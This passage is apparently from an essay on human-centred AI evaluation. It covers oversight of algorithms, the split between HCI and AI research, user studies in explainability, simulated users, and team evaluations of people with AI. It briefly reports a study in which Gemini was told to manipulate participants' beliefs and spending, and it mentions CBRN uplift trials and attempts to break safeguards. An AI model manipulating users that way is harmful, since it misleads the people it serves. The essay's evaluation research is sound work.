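This reply weakens Green's second step if he means that people can never oversee algorithms well. It weakens his third step less. A government can cite the Allegheny study in support of human oversight and then give its own staff far more cases and much less information than the Allegheny staff had. Time and staff are expensive, and agencies often buy algorithms to save on both. MASAI is an exception because AI both reduced the work and improved detection, but showing this took a trial of more than 100,000 women.

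Green's proposal can also prolong the mistakes that officials make without an algorithm, because an agency that spends two years proving that its oversight works keeps using its old procedure in the meantime. A fair review would have to compare the algorithm and its overseers with that old procedure rather than with perfect decisions, which almost no system can match.

Green and his critics could both accept a direct test of whether staff catch an algorithm's mistakes. Before acting on the algorithm's recommendations, an agency could mix 50 wrong ones with correct ones in its staff's ordinary work and count how many of each they reject. If staff catch only ten of the 50 under their normal caseload, the agency could halve the caseload or stop requiring a supervisor's signature, then repeat the test. If they still catch only ten, the agency has no grounds for citing their oversight as a safeguard.

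## Whether HCI has been absent from AI research

Some HCI researchers complain that AI developers have ignored their field. Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap*, argue that companies mostly develop AI to replace people's work instead of supporting it, and that research on human-centred AI has had little effect on patents or products. Complaints of this kind combine up to four claims:

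- nobody has studied how people use AI
- such studies are missing from AI conferences
- evaluations of AI models leave users out
- HCI findings do not shape products

Each claim needs different evidence, and a count that supports one of them may reveal nothing about the others.

### How the two fields grew apart

In *AI and HCI*, Grudin (2009) gives a history of the separation between the two fields. He had worked as an HCI researcher in several AI groups, including ones at MIT and Microsoft, and was puzzled that they had so little contact when both were interested in computers and intelligent behaviour.

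He thinks the two fields stayed apart because they had different goals. AI researchers wanted to build a machine that rivalled human intelligence, and their main sponsors were governments, which could wait decades for results. HCI researchers wanted to improve products that ordinary people were about to buy, often with support from companies that wanted results soon. Research on menus and screen layouts looked pointless to someone who expected machines to understand speech within a few years. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years.

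The two fields also had different ideas of evidence. Many of AI's founders were mathematicians who liked problems with exact rules, such as chess and theorem proving. A researcher can test a chess program without studying its users. HCI researchers believed that formal rules couldn't show whether a complex interface would work, so they had to test it on people.

Grudin adds that the fields competed for money and students. HCI grew during the "AI winters", when sponsors lost patience and cut AI funding. Several influential HCI laboratories formed in the winter that began in the mid-1970s, and many computer science departments hired HCI staff in the winter of the 1990s. HCI struggled when AI was in favour. In the 1980s, the American research consortium MCC rejected some HCI projects because they did not promise to raise productivity tenfold.

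Some of Grudin's examples don't fit this pattern. The success of the Macintosh brought computer scientists into HCI in the middle of the 1980s AI boom. During the AI winter that followed, the US National Science Foundation moved much of its budget for research on human interaction to AI topics. In the 2020s, AI research and HCI research on AI have grown together. Competition for money therefore explains only part of the separation.

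### Decades of research on people using AI

Grudin also lists researchers who worked in both fields. One was Pattie Maes of MIT, who in 1997 debated Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland about whether software should act on its users' behalf. Shneiderman defended *direct manipulation*, in which people act on visible objects, see the result at once and can undo it. He thought this kept users in control and made clear who was responsible for a mistake. Maes argued that computers had become too complicated for untrained people to direct every step, so software agents should learn a user's habits and take over some of the work. She agreed that users had to be able to understand and control their agents.

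Two years later, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft proposed a compromise in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a paper at CHI. His example was LookOut, a program that read an email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then open the calendar, ask first or do nothing, depending on the expected benefit of each. Suppose the benefits are as follows:

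| | The user wants to schedule a meeting | The user doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Open the calendar | +10 | −5 |
| Ask first | +9 | −1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

If *p* is the probability that she wants a meeting, the expected benefit is 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) for opening the calendar and 9*p* − (1 − *p*) for asking first. With these numbers, the program should do nothing when *p* is below 10%, ask when it is between 10% and 80%, and open the calendar without asking when it is above 80%. If an unwanted action would do more harm, the program should ask more often. A coding agent that asks permission for every command doesn't follow this approach, because it interrupts the user for harmless commands as well as dangerous ones.

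In 2019, Saleema Amershi and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, published *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*. They condensed more than 150 existing recommendations into 18, such as making clear how well a system works and making its mistakes easy to correct. They had 49 designers check the guidelines against 20 popular products. Human factors researchers had started earlier, with Bainbridge's 1983 paper on automation and the flight simulations of the 1990s.

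HCI work on AI has since grown quickly. *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI* (Pang, Schroeder and colleagues, 2025) found 153 papers on language models among the 4,077 that CHI published from 2020 to 2024, or just under 4%. But ChatGPT appeared after the submission deadline for the 2023 conference, so only the 2024 conference could include many studies of it. The researchers also searched only titles and abstracts, and left out work on other kinds of AI. They read 200 of the papers their search had rejected and found one that belonged, which suggests they missed about 20 in all.

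Not all of the 153 papers study users. In some, researchers used a language model to build a tool, analyse data or stand in for human participants. Still, HCI research on AI has clearly grown. Pang and colleagues cite an analysis of almost 17,000 papers on language models from 2018 to 2023, in which HCI and the effects on society were the two fastest-growing topics. By 2026, Freeman, Lampe and colleagues, in *The Global Impact of Generative AI on the HCI Landscape*, described a "boom" in AI research at CHI from both universities and companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also study people who use their products.

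The claim that nobody has studied people using AI is therefore false. Grudin's milder complaint was that the two fields had been in contact only sporadically, and that little work combining them reached either field's main conferences.

### User studies at AI conferences

*Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) estimates that about 9% of papers published between 2021 and 2023 at AAAI and NeurIPS, two major AI conferences, collected new data from people. McKee had a language model read the full text of every paper, because many mentioned participants only in a sentence or two of the methods or results.

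This figure probably overstates how much research there was on users, because it includes papers whose authors paid people to label data or rate a model's output. Someone who labels photographs for a training set isn't being studied as a user of AI.

Explainable AI is a better test. A paper on a faster training method may not need any participants, but a claim that an explanation helps people understand an AI is partly a claim about people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database of research papers and preprints for evidence that researchers test this claim. They also cite a smaller review by Nauta and colleagues (2023). Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, examined papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the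 leading machine learning conferences. The three reviews found very different shares:

| Review | Explainability papers examined | Share with a human study |
|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 from the database | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 from three conferences, 2023–24 | 11% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 300 from leading AI conferences | about 20% |

The 0.7% figure is almost certainly too low. To find papers that might contain a human study, Suh and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for a word such as "user" or "human" just before one such as "evaluation", "test" or "interview". They did not search for "user study" or "participant", so a paper whose abstract described "a user study with 40 participants" could count as having no human study. They read only the 253 papers that the search found, and 128 of those had tested something on people.

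Other reviews found many more. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) analysed 97 papers with human evaluations from just five years. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) counted 220 papers with user studies between January 2012 and July 2022, with the number per year rising from six in 2018 to 84 in 2021. *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 such papers. If all 607 were among the 18,254 papers in the larger search, the share with user studies would be at least 3.3%, almost five times the published figure.

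Suh and colleagues anticipated this objection. They wrote that even if their search had missed nine in ten of the relevant papers, only 7% would have tested their methods on people. An error of that size seems possible given the 11% figure from the three machine learning conferences, although those conferences may not be typical of the whole literature.

The 11% is uncertain too. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. They checked 25 of its answers and agreed with 22 (88%). Because the share is small, even a low error rate could change it substantially. If the model had wrongly reported a user study in 5% of the papers without one, and had missed none, the true share would be about 6%. The check covered all kinds of question, though, and the model may have been more accurate about user studies than about vaguer matters.

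Not every paper needs a user study. About 19% of the 617 papers concerned mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. If only specialists will use the result, they can often test it by changing part of the model and checking whether its behaviour changes as predicted. A user study matters most when a paper claims that its explanations help doctors, customers or other users.

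After removing off-topic papers, the Suh review had 237 papers whose titles or abstracts used terms suggesting that people had tested or given feedback on the method. Of these, 109 (46%) included no human evaluation, which may be the review's most worrying finding. Some compared the AI's explanations with labels that people had written earlier, and others argued that their method was explainable by design. The 46% figure doesn't depend on how many papers the search missed, though it covers only a small part of the field. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where she works, that she had expected 30% to 40% of all explainability papers to include human validation.

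A count of user studies also doesn't measure their quality. Of the 128 papers that tested people, 13 did not report how many people they tested. Some tested only two or three experts, and many measured little more than whether an explanation seemed explainable. Pičulin and colleagues found that most of the 607 papers they analysed lacked a comparison with a baseline or with placebo explanations, which look real but contain no useful information. If people trust an AI just as much after reading a placebo, the real explanation may reassure them without informing them.

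Some user studies therefore do appear at AI conferences, but they are uncommon. Having so few is a serious weakness in explainability research, where many papers make claims about people without testing those claims, but it is not a problem in much of the rest of AI research.

### Safety evaluations without users

In *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, Weidinger and Isaac (2023) report what Google DeepMind researchers and their colleagues found when they collected safety evaluations of generative AI. They sorted the evaluations into three layers:

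| Layer | What an evaluation of misinformation might examine | Share of evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | How often the model makes false claims | 85.6% |
| Human interaction | Whether people who use the model come to believe them | 9.1% |
| Systemic impact | Whether the false beliefs spread and damage public trust | 5.3% |

A model's score alone is a poor guide to how the model affects its users, as with accuracy in ChatBench. Users may believe a false claim that the model rarely makes, or easily spot one that it makes often.

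The shares are based on the number of evaluations and don't measure the effort behind each one. A set of 500 prompts that a developer can run overnight counts as one evaluation, as does a year-long experiment with 2,000 people. Tests without users would probably outnumber tests with them even if developers spent the same amount on both. The collection also couldn't include tests that companies kept private, and it doesn't show how often developers ran each test or whether they acted on the results.

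The count also dates from October 2023. Research on the human interaction layer has grown a lot since then, including studies of sycophancy and disempowerment. Its share may not have risen, however, because researchers have also produced many new benchmarks.

The claim that evaluations leave users out was thus mostly right about published safety evaluations in 2023. It is probably less true now, but a new count is needed to show how much has changed. That count would be more useful if it also recorded which evaluations companies complete before releasing a model, since a study of users published a year after release can help with the next model but comes too late to protect people who have already been using the current one.

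### Patents and products

To support their case, Constantinides and Quercia write that AI patents have cited only 13.4% of papers from HCI conferences, compared with 25% of those from computer vision, the part of AI that analyses images. They take the figures from *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2023), but that paper counted citations in all kinds of US patents, not only AI patents.

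The comparison is also uneven. The 13.4% covers 20 conferences that SIGCHI, the main professional body for HCI, sponsors, including small and specialised ones. The 25% covers only the three leading conferences in computer vision. Cao and colleagues give a fairer comparison between leading conferences in each field:

| Field | Share of papers that US patents cite |
|---|---|
| Computer vision (three conferences) | 25% |
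| HCI (four conferences) | 20.1% |
| Natural language processing (three conferences) | 11% |
| General AI (AAAI and IJCAI) | 5% |

The share for science as a whole is about 1.5%. HCI's 13.4% is not good evidence that the field has failed to reach industry. By that standard, general AI research, at 5%, would have failed much worse, which is hard to believe.

Patent citations can overstate influence, because many patents never lead to a product and a patent examiner may add a citation to a paper the inventor never read. When Cao and colleagues counted only citations in the main text of a patent, which are more likely to come from the inventor, the share for the four HCI conferences fell to 4.1%, still higher than the 1.4% for science overall. Patent citations can also understate influence, because a company can adopt a design guideline or testing method without patenting anything.

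Patents mostly cite HCI research on new devices and ways of controlling them, and are much less likely to cite theory or social research. The HCI paper they cite most often describes a touch-sensitive tablet from 1985 that could detect several fingers at once, an idea that took 22 years to reach a commercial product. An experiment showing that people accept a chatbot's wrong answers could change a product without being cited in a patent.

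These figures also provide little evidence about current AI. The data end in 2018, four years before ChatGPT, and HCI papers were on average 10.5 years old when a patent cited them. At that pace, patents would not cite a 2024 experiment on language models until the mid-2030s.

Constantinides and Quercia also draw on their earlier analyses of 24,758 AI patents from the past decade. They report that most of the inventions suit tasks that a machine could take over, especially predictable ones that people do alone, and that few support people working together. The analyses were not designed to measure HCI's influence, and they are better evidence of what inventors work on. A patent also doesn't determine how an organisation will use the invention. For example, the software in the Swedish breast screening trial scored mammograms automatically, but at least one radiologist still read every examination.

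Microsoft's guidance for product teams is a more direct sign that research on users affects AI products. Another is Anthropic's use of its permission-prompt experiment to help justify an automated check in Claude Code, though HCI researchers who favour more human control may not welcome that check.

HCI research does shape products, since patents cite it more often than most other research. It is unclear how much the research on overreliance has changed chatbots and agents. Finding out would require records of design decisions, which companies rarely publish, or a comparison of products before and after a finding became known.

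### Why AI researchers run few user studies

AI conferences reward new methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 77% of the explainability papers they examined proposed a new method. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) argues that this publishing culture discourages large user studies of existing methods, especially when the methods turn out not to work. A study showing that a popular explanation method doesn't help users may be harder to publish than a new, untested method.

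User studies also cost more and take longer than benchmarks. Testing each of 20 versions of a model with 200 people would cost €28,000 in participant payments alone, at about €7 per person, roughly what participants in the hotel review experiment could earn. A large company could easily afford this, but a doctoral student probably couldn't. The company would still have to wait for the results, while a benchmark could rank all 20 versions in a day. Developers therefore have good reason to use benchmarks for routine comparisons and save user studies for a few important decisions.

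Some AI researchers may also lack training in studies of people. In McKee's review, 54% of the NeurIPS papers that collected human data reported an independent ethical review, compared with only 10% of such papers at AAAI. Some researchers may have had a review without mentioning it, and whether paid labelling needs one is debatable. But reporting these reviews is standard practice in psychology and HCI, so the figures suggest that AI researchers have not fully adopted these norms.

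Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explainability methods. Fifteen said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and only four had run a user study. The sample is small, but the results suggest that some people would need help to run a good study even if they had the money.

### Why HCI findings are hard for AI researchers to use

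HCI researchers have usually studied a technology once it was coming into widespread use. Grudin notes that graphical interfaces had existed since the early 1960s, but CHI focused on them only after they succeeded commercially in 1985. This keeps research close to products that people use, but it also means that HCI researchers may arrive after AI developers have made the main design decisions. Outside researchers could hardly have studied how millions of people use ChatGPT before its release, although they could have tested prototypes.

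Small samples are another problem. Kelly Caine found in 2016 that the most common sample size in papers from CHI 2014 was 12. This can be enough for HCI's traditional purpose of finding serious faults in a design. If a confusing button stops half of all users, a test with five people has a 97% chance of revealing it. But if six of 12 people accept an AI's wrong answer, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 79%. An AI researcher can't tell from 12 people whether a new model has lowered overreliance by five percentage points.

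Many experiments on reliance are much larger, with hundreds or thousands of participants, so small samples aren't a problem across the whole field. But a large sample doesn't help if it doesn't represent the people the study draws conclusions about. Peters and Carman criticise explainability studies for generalising their results without justifying their choice of participants, since doctors and patients, for example, may need different explanations.

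Other researchers may also be unable to repeat the work. Pang and colleagues found that HCI researchers overwhelmingly studied closed models, which only their owners can inspect. If the owner changes or withdraws a model, nobody can run the same experiment again. Collins points out in *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research* that CHI encourages researchers to share supplementary materials but does not require them. NeurIPS also only encourages researchers to submit their code, so weak rules on sharing are not unique to HCI. However, a missing questionnaire may do more damage than missing code, because small changes in a question's wording can change people's answers.

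Publication is also slow compared with the pace of AI. CHI usually takes submissions in September and takes place the following April or May. A team that starts testing a chatbot in January may present its results about 16 months later, when the company may already have replaced the model. Researchers can share results sooner by posting a preprint, but they still have to recruit participants and analyse the data. Their findings about people may remain valid for years, but a developer choosing between two new models this week can't wait for a user study of them.

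## Proposals for human-centred AI research and the objections to them

Some AI researchers want their field to measure how well people work with a model, as well as how well the model works alone. Their proposals cover coding agents, teams of people and AI, and conversations whose effects build up over time. All of them would make evaluation slower and more expensive, so much of the debate is about which tests need real people.

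### Four measures for coding agents

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, argue as follows:

1. Researchers mostly measure whether an agent can finish a programming task alone, and they set harder tasks once agents succeed.
2. Agents now do this well enough that the main obstacles lie elsewhere. They misunderstand what users want, produce work that is hard to check, and act in ways that are hard to control.
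3. Real programming involves changing goals, partial delegation and repeated feedback, which these benchmarks leave out.
4. If researchers keep optimising for solo success, the practical gains will therefore shrink.

Wang and colleagues call their position a hypothesis, and its second step has the least support. They cite a 2025 survey in which nearly half of the developers using AI coding tools did not trust the output, but developers may distrust it because the code is wrong, which is a failure of the tools' solo ability. They also show that agents' code changes on a popular benchmark are consistently longer than the reference solutions. Longer changes probably take more effort to check, but the comparison didn't measure this.

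They propose four measures:

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Task alignment | The task the user has in mind and the task the agent has inferred |
| Steerability | What the agent does after the user steps in and what it should have done in response |
| Verifiability | The user's verdict on the agent's work and the correct verdict |
| Adaptability | The agent's performance after it has gained experience and its performance at the start |

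Verifiability is the probability that the user correctly judges whether the AI's output is right. Suppose an agent writes 100 code changes, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The user approves 76 of the right ones and rejects 8 of the wrong ones. She judges 76 + 8 = 84 changes correctly, so verifiability is 84%.

By comparison, a user who approved every change unread would score 80%. If a better agent got 95 changes right, that user would score 95% and still catch no mistakes. Simple agreement therefore rises with the agent's accuracy, even if its work is no easier to check. Wang and colleagues leave the choice of agreement measure open, so researchers could instead average the share of right changes she approves (95%) and the share of wrong ones she rejects (40%). Her score would then be 67.5%, while approving everything would always score 50%. Researchers would also need to record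 how long she took, since a correct verdict is less useful if it takes hours.

The measures also need reference answers that researchers often lack. Researchers can calculate verifiability most easily for tasks with thorough automatic tests, where the user's own verdict matters least. Measuring task alignment requires a written description of what the user wants, which the user may not know until she sees a first version.

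Wang and colleagues criticise earlier work for measuring adaptability by task success without asking whether a human partner benefits, yet their own formula also uses task performance. To avoid the same criticism, they would have to count the user's effort as part of performance, for example by recording how often she has to repeat an instruction.

### Evaluating people and AI as a team

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) make a broader case in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML. They observe that AI researchers usually call a problem solved when a system working alone beats a human. They argue that because benchmarks steer development, this standard encourages companies to build systems that replace workers, which could widen inequality and leave people with less power. It also gives developers little reason to improve a model's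 ability to ask good questions, express uncertainty or help people learn.

The link between benchmarks and jobs is the weaker part of this argument. Companies also automate to save on wages, and would probably do so whatever researchers measured. A team evaluation might help them justify cutting jobs, by showing that one person with an AI can do the work of five. The point about neglected abilities is more convincing, because a developer who never tests whether a model asks useful questions can't tell whether a new version is better at asking them.

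Kulveit and colleagues would keep tests of the model alone as the first of three tiers:

1. Model-only tests screen for basic abilities quickly and cheaply.
2. Tests with simulated users, or other stand-ins for people, let developers try out ways of working together.
3. Studies with real participants assess systems that are close to deployment, or establish how well teams perform in a new area.

A proposed first benchmark would use real problems reported in open-source software projects. The study would compare people alone, the AI alone, people working with the AI in real time, and people who hand work to the AI and return to it later. Researchers would record how many problems each group solved, how good the code was, how long the work took, and whether people were right to accept or override the AI's suggestions. They would also test how well people program without AI before and after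 the session.

Testing the AI alone is essential, because otherwise a team could score highly when the AI did everything and the person just clicked "approve". The tests without AI could show whether people had learned anything, though a single session would not reveal a slow loss of skill.

### Effects that no single answer contains

In *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025) imagine a student who talks to an AI companion every day for several months. Every reply would pass a standard safety test that scores replies one at a time, but the student's decisions and emotional life gradually come to depend on the companion.

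An interactive evaluation would also record:

- the user's feelings and attitudes, including regret about a decision
- what she does during the conversation, such as how many questions she asks and how often she revises something
- what she does afterwards, such as following the advice or disclosing personal information
- the quality of whatever she and the model produce

A test of single answers misses almost all of this. It also misses model behaviour that appears only after several exchanges, and small biases that matter only when they accumulate. However, some of these records are ambiguous. A user may make fewer revisions because the first draft was better or because she has stopped reading carefully, so researchers would still need to know whether the final work was correct.

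Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that developers could make such evaluations cheaper by using automated tests to look for model behaviours that experiments have already shown to affect people. This may work for some harms, but a large study of manipulation suggests that it won't work for all.

### Tests that developers and evaluators already run with people

That study, Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their view on a question about public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. They then either discussed the question with the model for at least five exchanges or read information cards, and rated their view again. Afterwards they could act on that view, including by committing money. The researchers told the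 model to argue for one side and, in some conversations, to use specific manipulative techniques.

The model changed both beliefs and behaviour, and the effects varied between topics and countries. But the frequency of manipulative techniques did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds, so a developer who only counted such techniques could misjudge the danger. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal in every conversation, so the study shows what the model can do when somebody sets it up to persuade, rather than how it affects people in ordinary use.

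Google reported some of these results in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro. Developers usually publish model cards when they release a model, so at least some of the testing probably took place before the release.

Developers also test whether a model helps people do dangerous things, such as planning a biological attack. Kulveit and colleagues point out that these tests already evaluate a human-AI team, with a harmful outcome as the team's goal. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists several of these trials. In Anthropic's, people with Claude Opus 4 performed 2.53 times as well as people without it, and the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4 was 1.70. Some of the other trials had only eight or ten participants, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Developers could use the same design to measure how much a model helps or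 misleads a nurse.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried combining several kinds of test. Five organisations submitted seven applications to its pilot, as Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. Each kind of test produced a risk score out of ten, and NIST (2025) published these examples:

| Application | Prepared prompts | Deliberate attempts to break safeguards | Realistic use by people |
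|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide that should avoid spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The meal planner looked riskiest with prepared prompts and least risky in realistic use, while the TV guide showed the reverse. These differences are only suggestive, because NIST used eight prepared prompts for the meal planner and three for the TV guide. Also, only the scores for realistic use include people's own ratings of the application.

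NIST asked these users whether they trusted the application, whether they could rely on it and how likely they were to act on its suggestions, such as by cooking the meal. Their responses don't show whether a wrong answer misled them. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) describes a study in which some participants saw a description that did not match the model they then used. Ratings reflected people's expectations more than the model's performance, so an evaluation based only on ratings could reward good marketing.

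### Whether simulated users make the same mistakes as people

Simulated users would make the second tier cheap to run, but they are useful only if they behave enough like people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users, all playing customers in the same 165 airline and shopping tasks. The customer service agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users.

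The simulated users made the agent's job easier by giving more details at the start and complaining less when something went wrong. About 49% of the messages from one simulator built on GPT-4o were polite, compared with 15% of people's messages. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. When the researchers instructed one simulator to behave more like the participants, its overall score for resembling them fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

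Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that tests with simulated users underestimated an agent's success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Because the error isn't constant, it could distort how developers rank their agents as well as the success rates themselves. Changing only the model that played the user changed the success rate by up to nine percentage points. Tests with a single simulated user also can't show differences between groups of real users. Among the American participants, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English.

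More difficult simulated users are not necessarily more realistic. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes simulators that are trained on real conversations and expose weaknesses that more cooperative simulators hide. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also found lower success rates with specialised simulators, but they attribute this to the simulators' poor grasp of their assigned roles.

The people in these experiments are an imperfect standard too. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that researchers give paid role-players a goal, just as they do simulated users, so neither can decide, as a real customer might, that the purchase isn't worth making.

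Researchers also need a way to tell a good simulator from a bad one. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) introduced ten kinds of fault into simulated users, then applied four existing sets of quality checks. The best sets detected six of the ten. Some overall scores were even higher for simulated users instructed to approve broken work. The researchers also designed their own set of checks, which detected all ten faults, but they had chosen the faults themselves.

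A simulator for studying overreliance should miss the same mistakes that people miss, about as often as they do. If real users accept 60% of an agent's mistakes, a simulated user who accepts none will make the agent look much safer than it is, and one who accepts all of them will hide any improvement. Researchers can find out whether the simulator matches people only by testing people.

Replacing people's ratings with models' predictions has similar limits. For *Research-Oriented Human-Centric Evaluation for Foundation Models*, Guo, Ji and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 604 sessions in which people worked with a model for 20 minutes. They had other models predict whether each rating was low, medium or high. The best model was right 51.5% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Some of the errors may reflect disagreement among the people who gave the ratings, so 100%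 accuracy is probably unrealistic.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that simulated users probably underrepresent human biases, fatigue and emotion, and would use simulated users only for screening and early design. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing agents on many tasks in simulation, repeating a smaller set of tasks with people, and reporting whether the agents' ranking changes. This is a sensible compromise, as long as the smaller set includes mistakes that are hard for people to spot.

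### Cost and speed

Studies with people are expensive but affordable for many questions. Suppose 40% of people accept a wrong answer from the current model, and a developer wants to know whether a new model reduces this to 35%. With one decision per person, the developer would need about 1,500 people per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the earlier figure of about €7 per person, paying participants for both models would cost about €21,000.

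Recruiting doctors and lawyers for studies would cost far more than recruiting online workers. Kulveit and colleagues hope that shared platforms would reduce the cost by handling recruitment, much as specialist companies now recruit patients for clinical trials. They suggest accounting for differences between participants by having the same people try several systems and measuring how skilled each person is at working with AI.

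The objection that developers will replace a model before the results appear is harder to answer. A developer with participants and procedures ready could finish a short study before release, and the third tier requires this only for models that are nearly ready. But nobody can measure the effect of six months' use in two weeks, so researchers studying dependence or loss of skill will have to follow users after release. Their findings will stay useful for longer if they compare features that later models are likely to share, such as a warm tone or a memory of past conversations, rather than two particular models.

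### Whether this belongs in AI research

Wang and colleagues discuss the view that AI researchers should improve capabilities and leave human concerns to product designers. They reply that designers can't always add good collaboration afterwards. They cite the step from GPT-3 to ChatGPT, for which OpenAI used people's preferences to train the model itself.

That example supports their reply, but it also shows the danger in their proposal, because preference training can make wrong answers more convincing. Their example of the company Cursor carries the same risk. Cursor studied more than 400 million daily decisions to accept or reject its code suggestions, and learned that when to offer a suggestion matters as much as what it contains. But people also accept wrong suggestions, so training a model only to increase acceptance could increase overreliance.

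Other critics think that AI researchers should simply use the methods HCI already has. Kulveit and colleagues answer that these methods rely on questionnaires, trained observers, or participants who describe their thoughts aloud. Such methods don't work for a public leaderboard with hundreds of remote entries, or for training, which needs a signal that a computer can calculate from the record of a conversation. Somebody would first have to show that the signal measures what it is supposed to.

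This is a good reply for leaderboards and training, but it is less relevant to a company deciding whether to release a product. The company can use existing methods, such as comparing people's answers before and after they see the AI's advice, to measure how often users accept the AI's mistakes. To decide on a release, it mainly needs to run the study and act on the result.

### Agents that may need no human partner

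The most serious objection is that better agents will make these proposals unnecessary. Wang and colleagues discuss a March 2025 forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would soon write 90% of code. AI had reached that share at the software company He and colleagues followed, but people there still reviewed most of the changes.

The strongest form of the objection starts with tasks for which an automatic check is more reliable than a human reviewer. It doesn't require AI to be better than people at everything. For example, a proof checker is a program that tests every step of a formal mathematical proof. A reviewer who disagrees with its result on a step is almost certainly wrong, and waiting for her approval only causes delay. In Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment, human testers caught the dangerous command about one time in seven, so an automatic check that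 stopped it more often than that would have done better.

As developers build such checks for more tasks, there will be less work where a human partner improves the result. Research on collaboration could then be counterproductive, because it might reward agents for pausing to ask questions they could have answered themselves.

Wang and colleagues reply that people's effort will move from writing code to specifying what it should do and evaluating the result. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a theorem, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. Similarly, a program can pass every test and still collect data that its users never agreed to share. When a client tells an investment agent to be "more conservative", the right response depends on whether she is a retiree or a recent graduate, and on how much she is willing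 to lose.

When automatic checks and people disagree, it is also not always obvious which is right. In the customer service experiment, people judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic check had marked as failures. Zhou, Sun and colleagues take this as evidence against the check, which accepts only one final state of the database and may reject other valid solutions. But some participants may have believed an agent that told them everything was fine when it had changed the wrong booking, even though the interface displayed its actions as well as its messages.

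The reply from Wang and colleagues therefore doesn't show that people will stay involved in most of the work. One person might set the goals for hundreds of agents and never look at their code. Agents may also become good at predicting what people want. People would still decide which goals to pursue, how much risk to accept and who bears it, and when to stop a system. They may want to keep these decisions even if an AI could predict their choices, because the decisions concern their own lives or because others have given them the authority to decide.

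Task alignment and steerability would matter more to such a person than the ability to check each line of code. She would also need to verify the agents' reports about work she had not seen, which could be harder than reviewing the work itself.

Evaluating people and AI together can also show when a person is no longer needed, which a test of the AI alone cannot. If the AI alone does best in the comparison that Kulveit and colleagues propose, even after researchers count serious mistakes more heavily than minor ones, a company has good reason to stop asking people to review that task.
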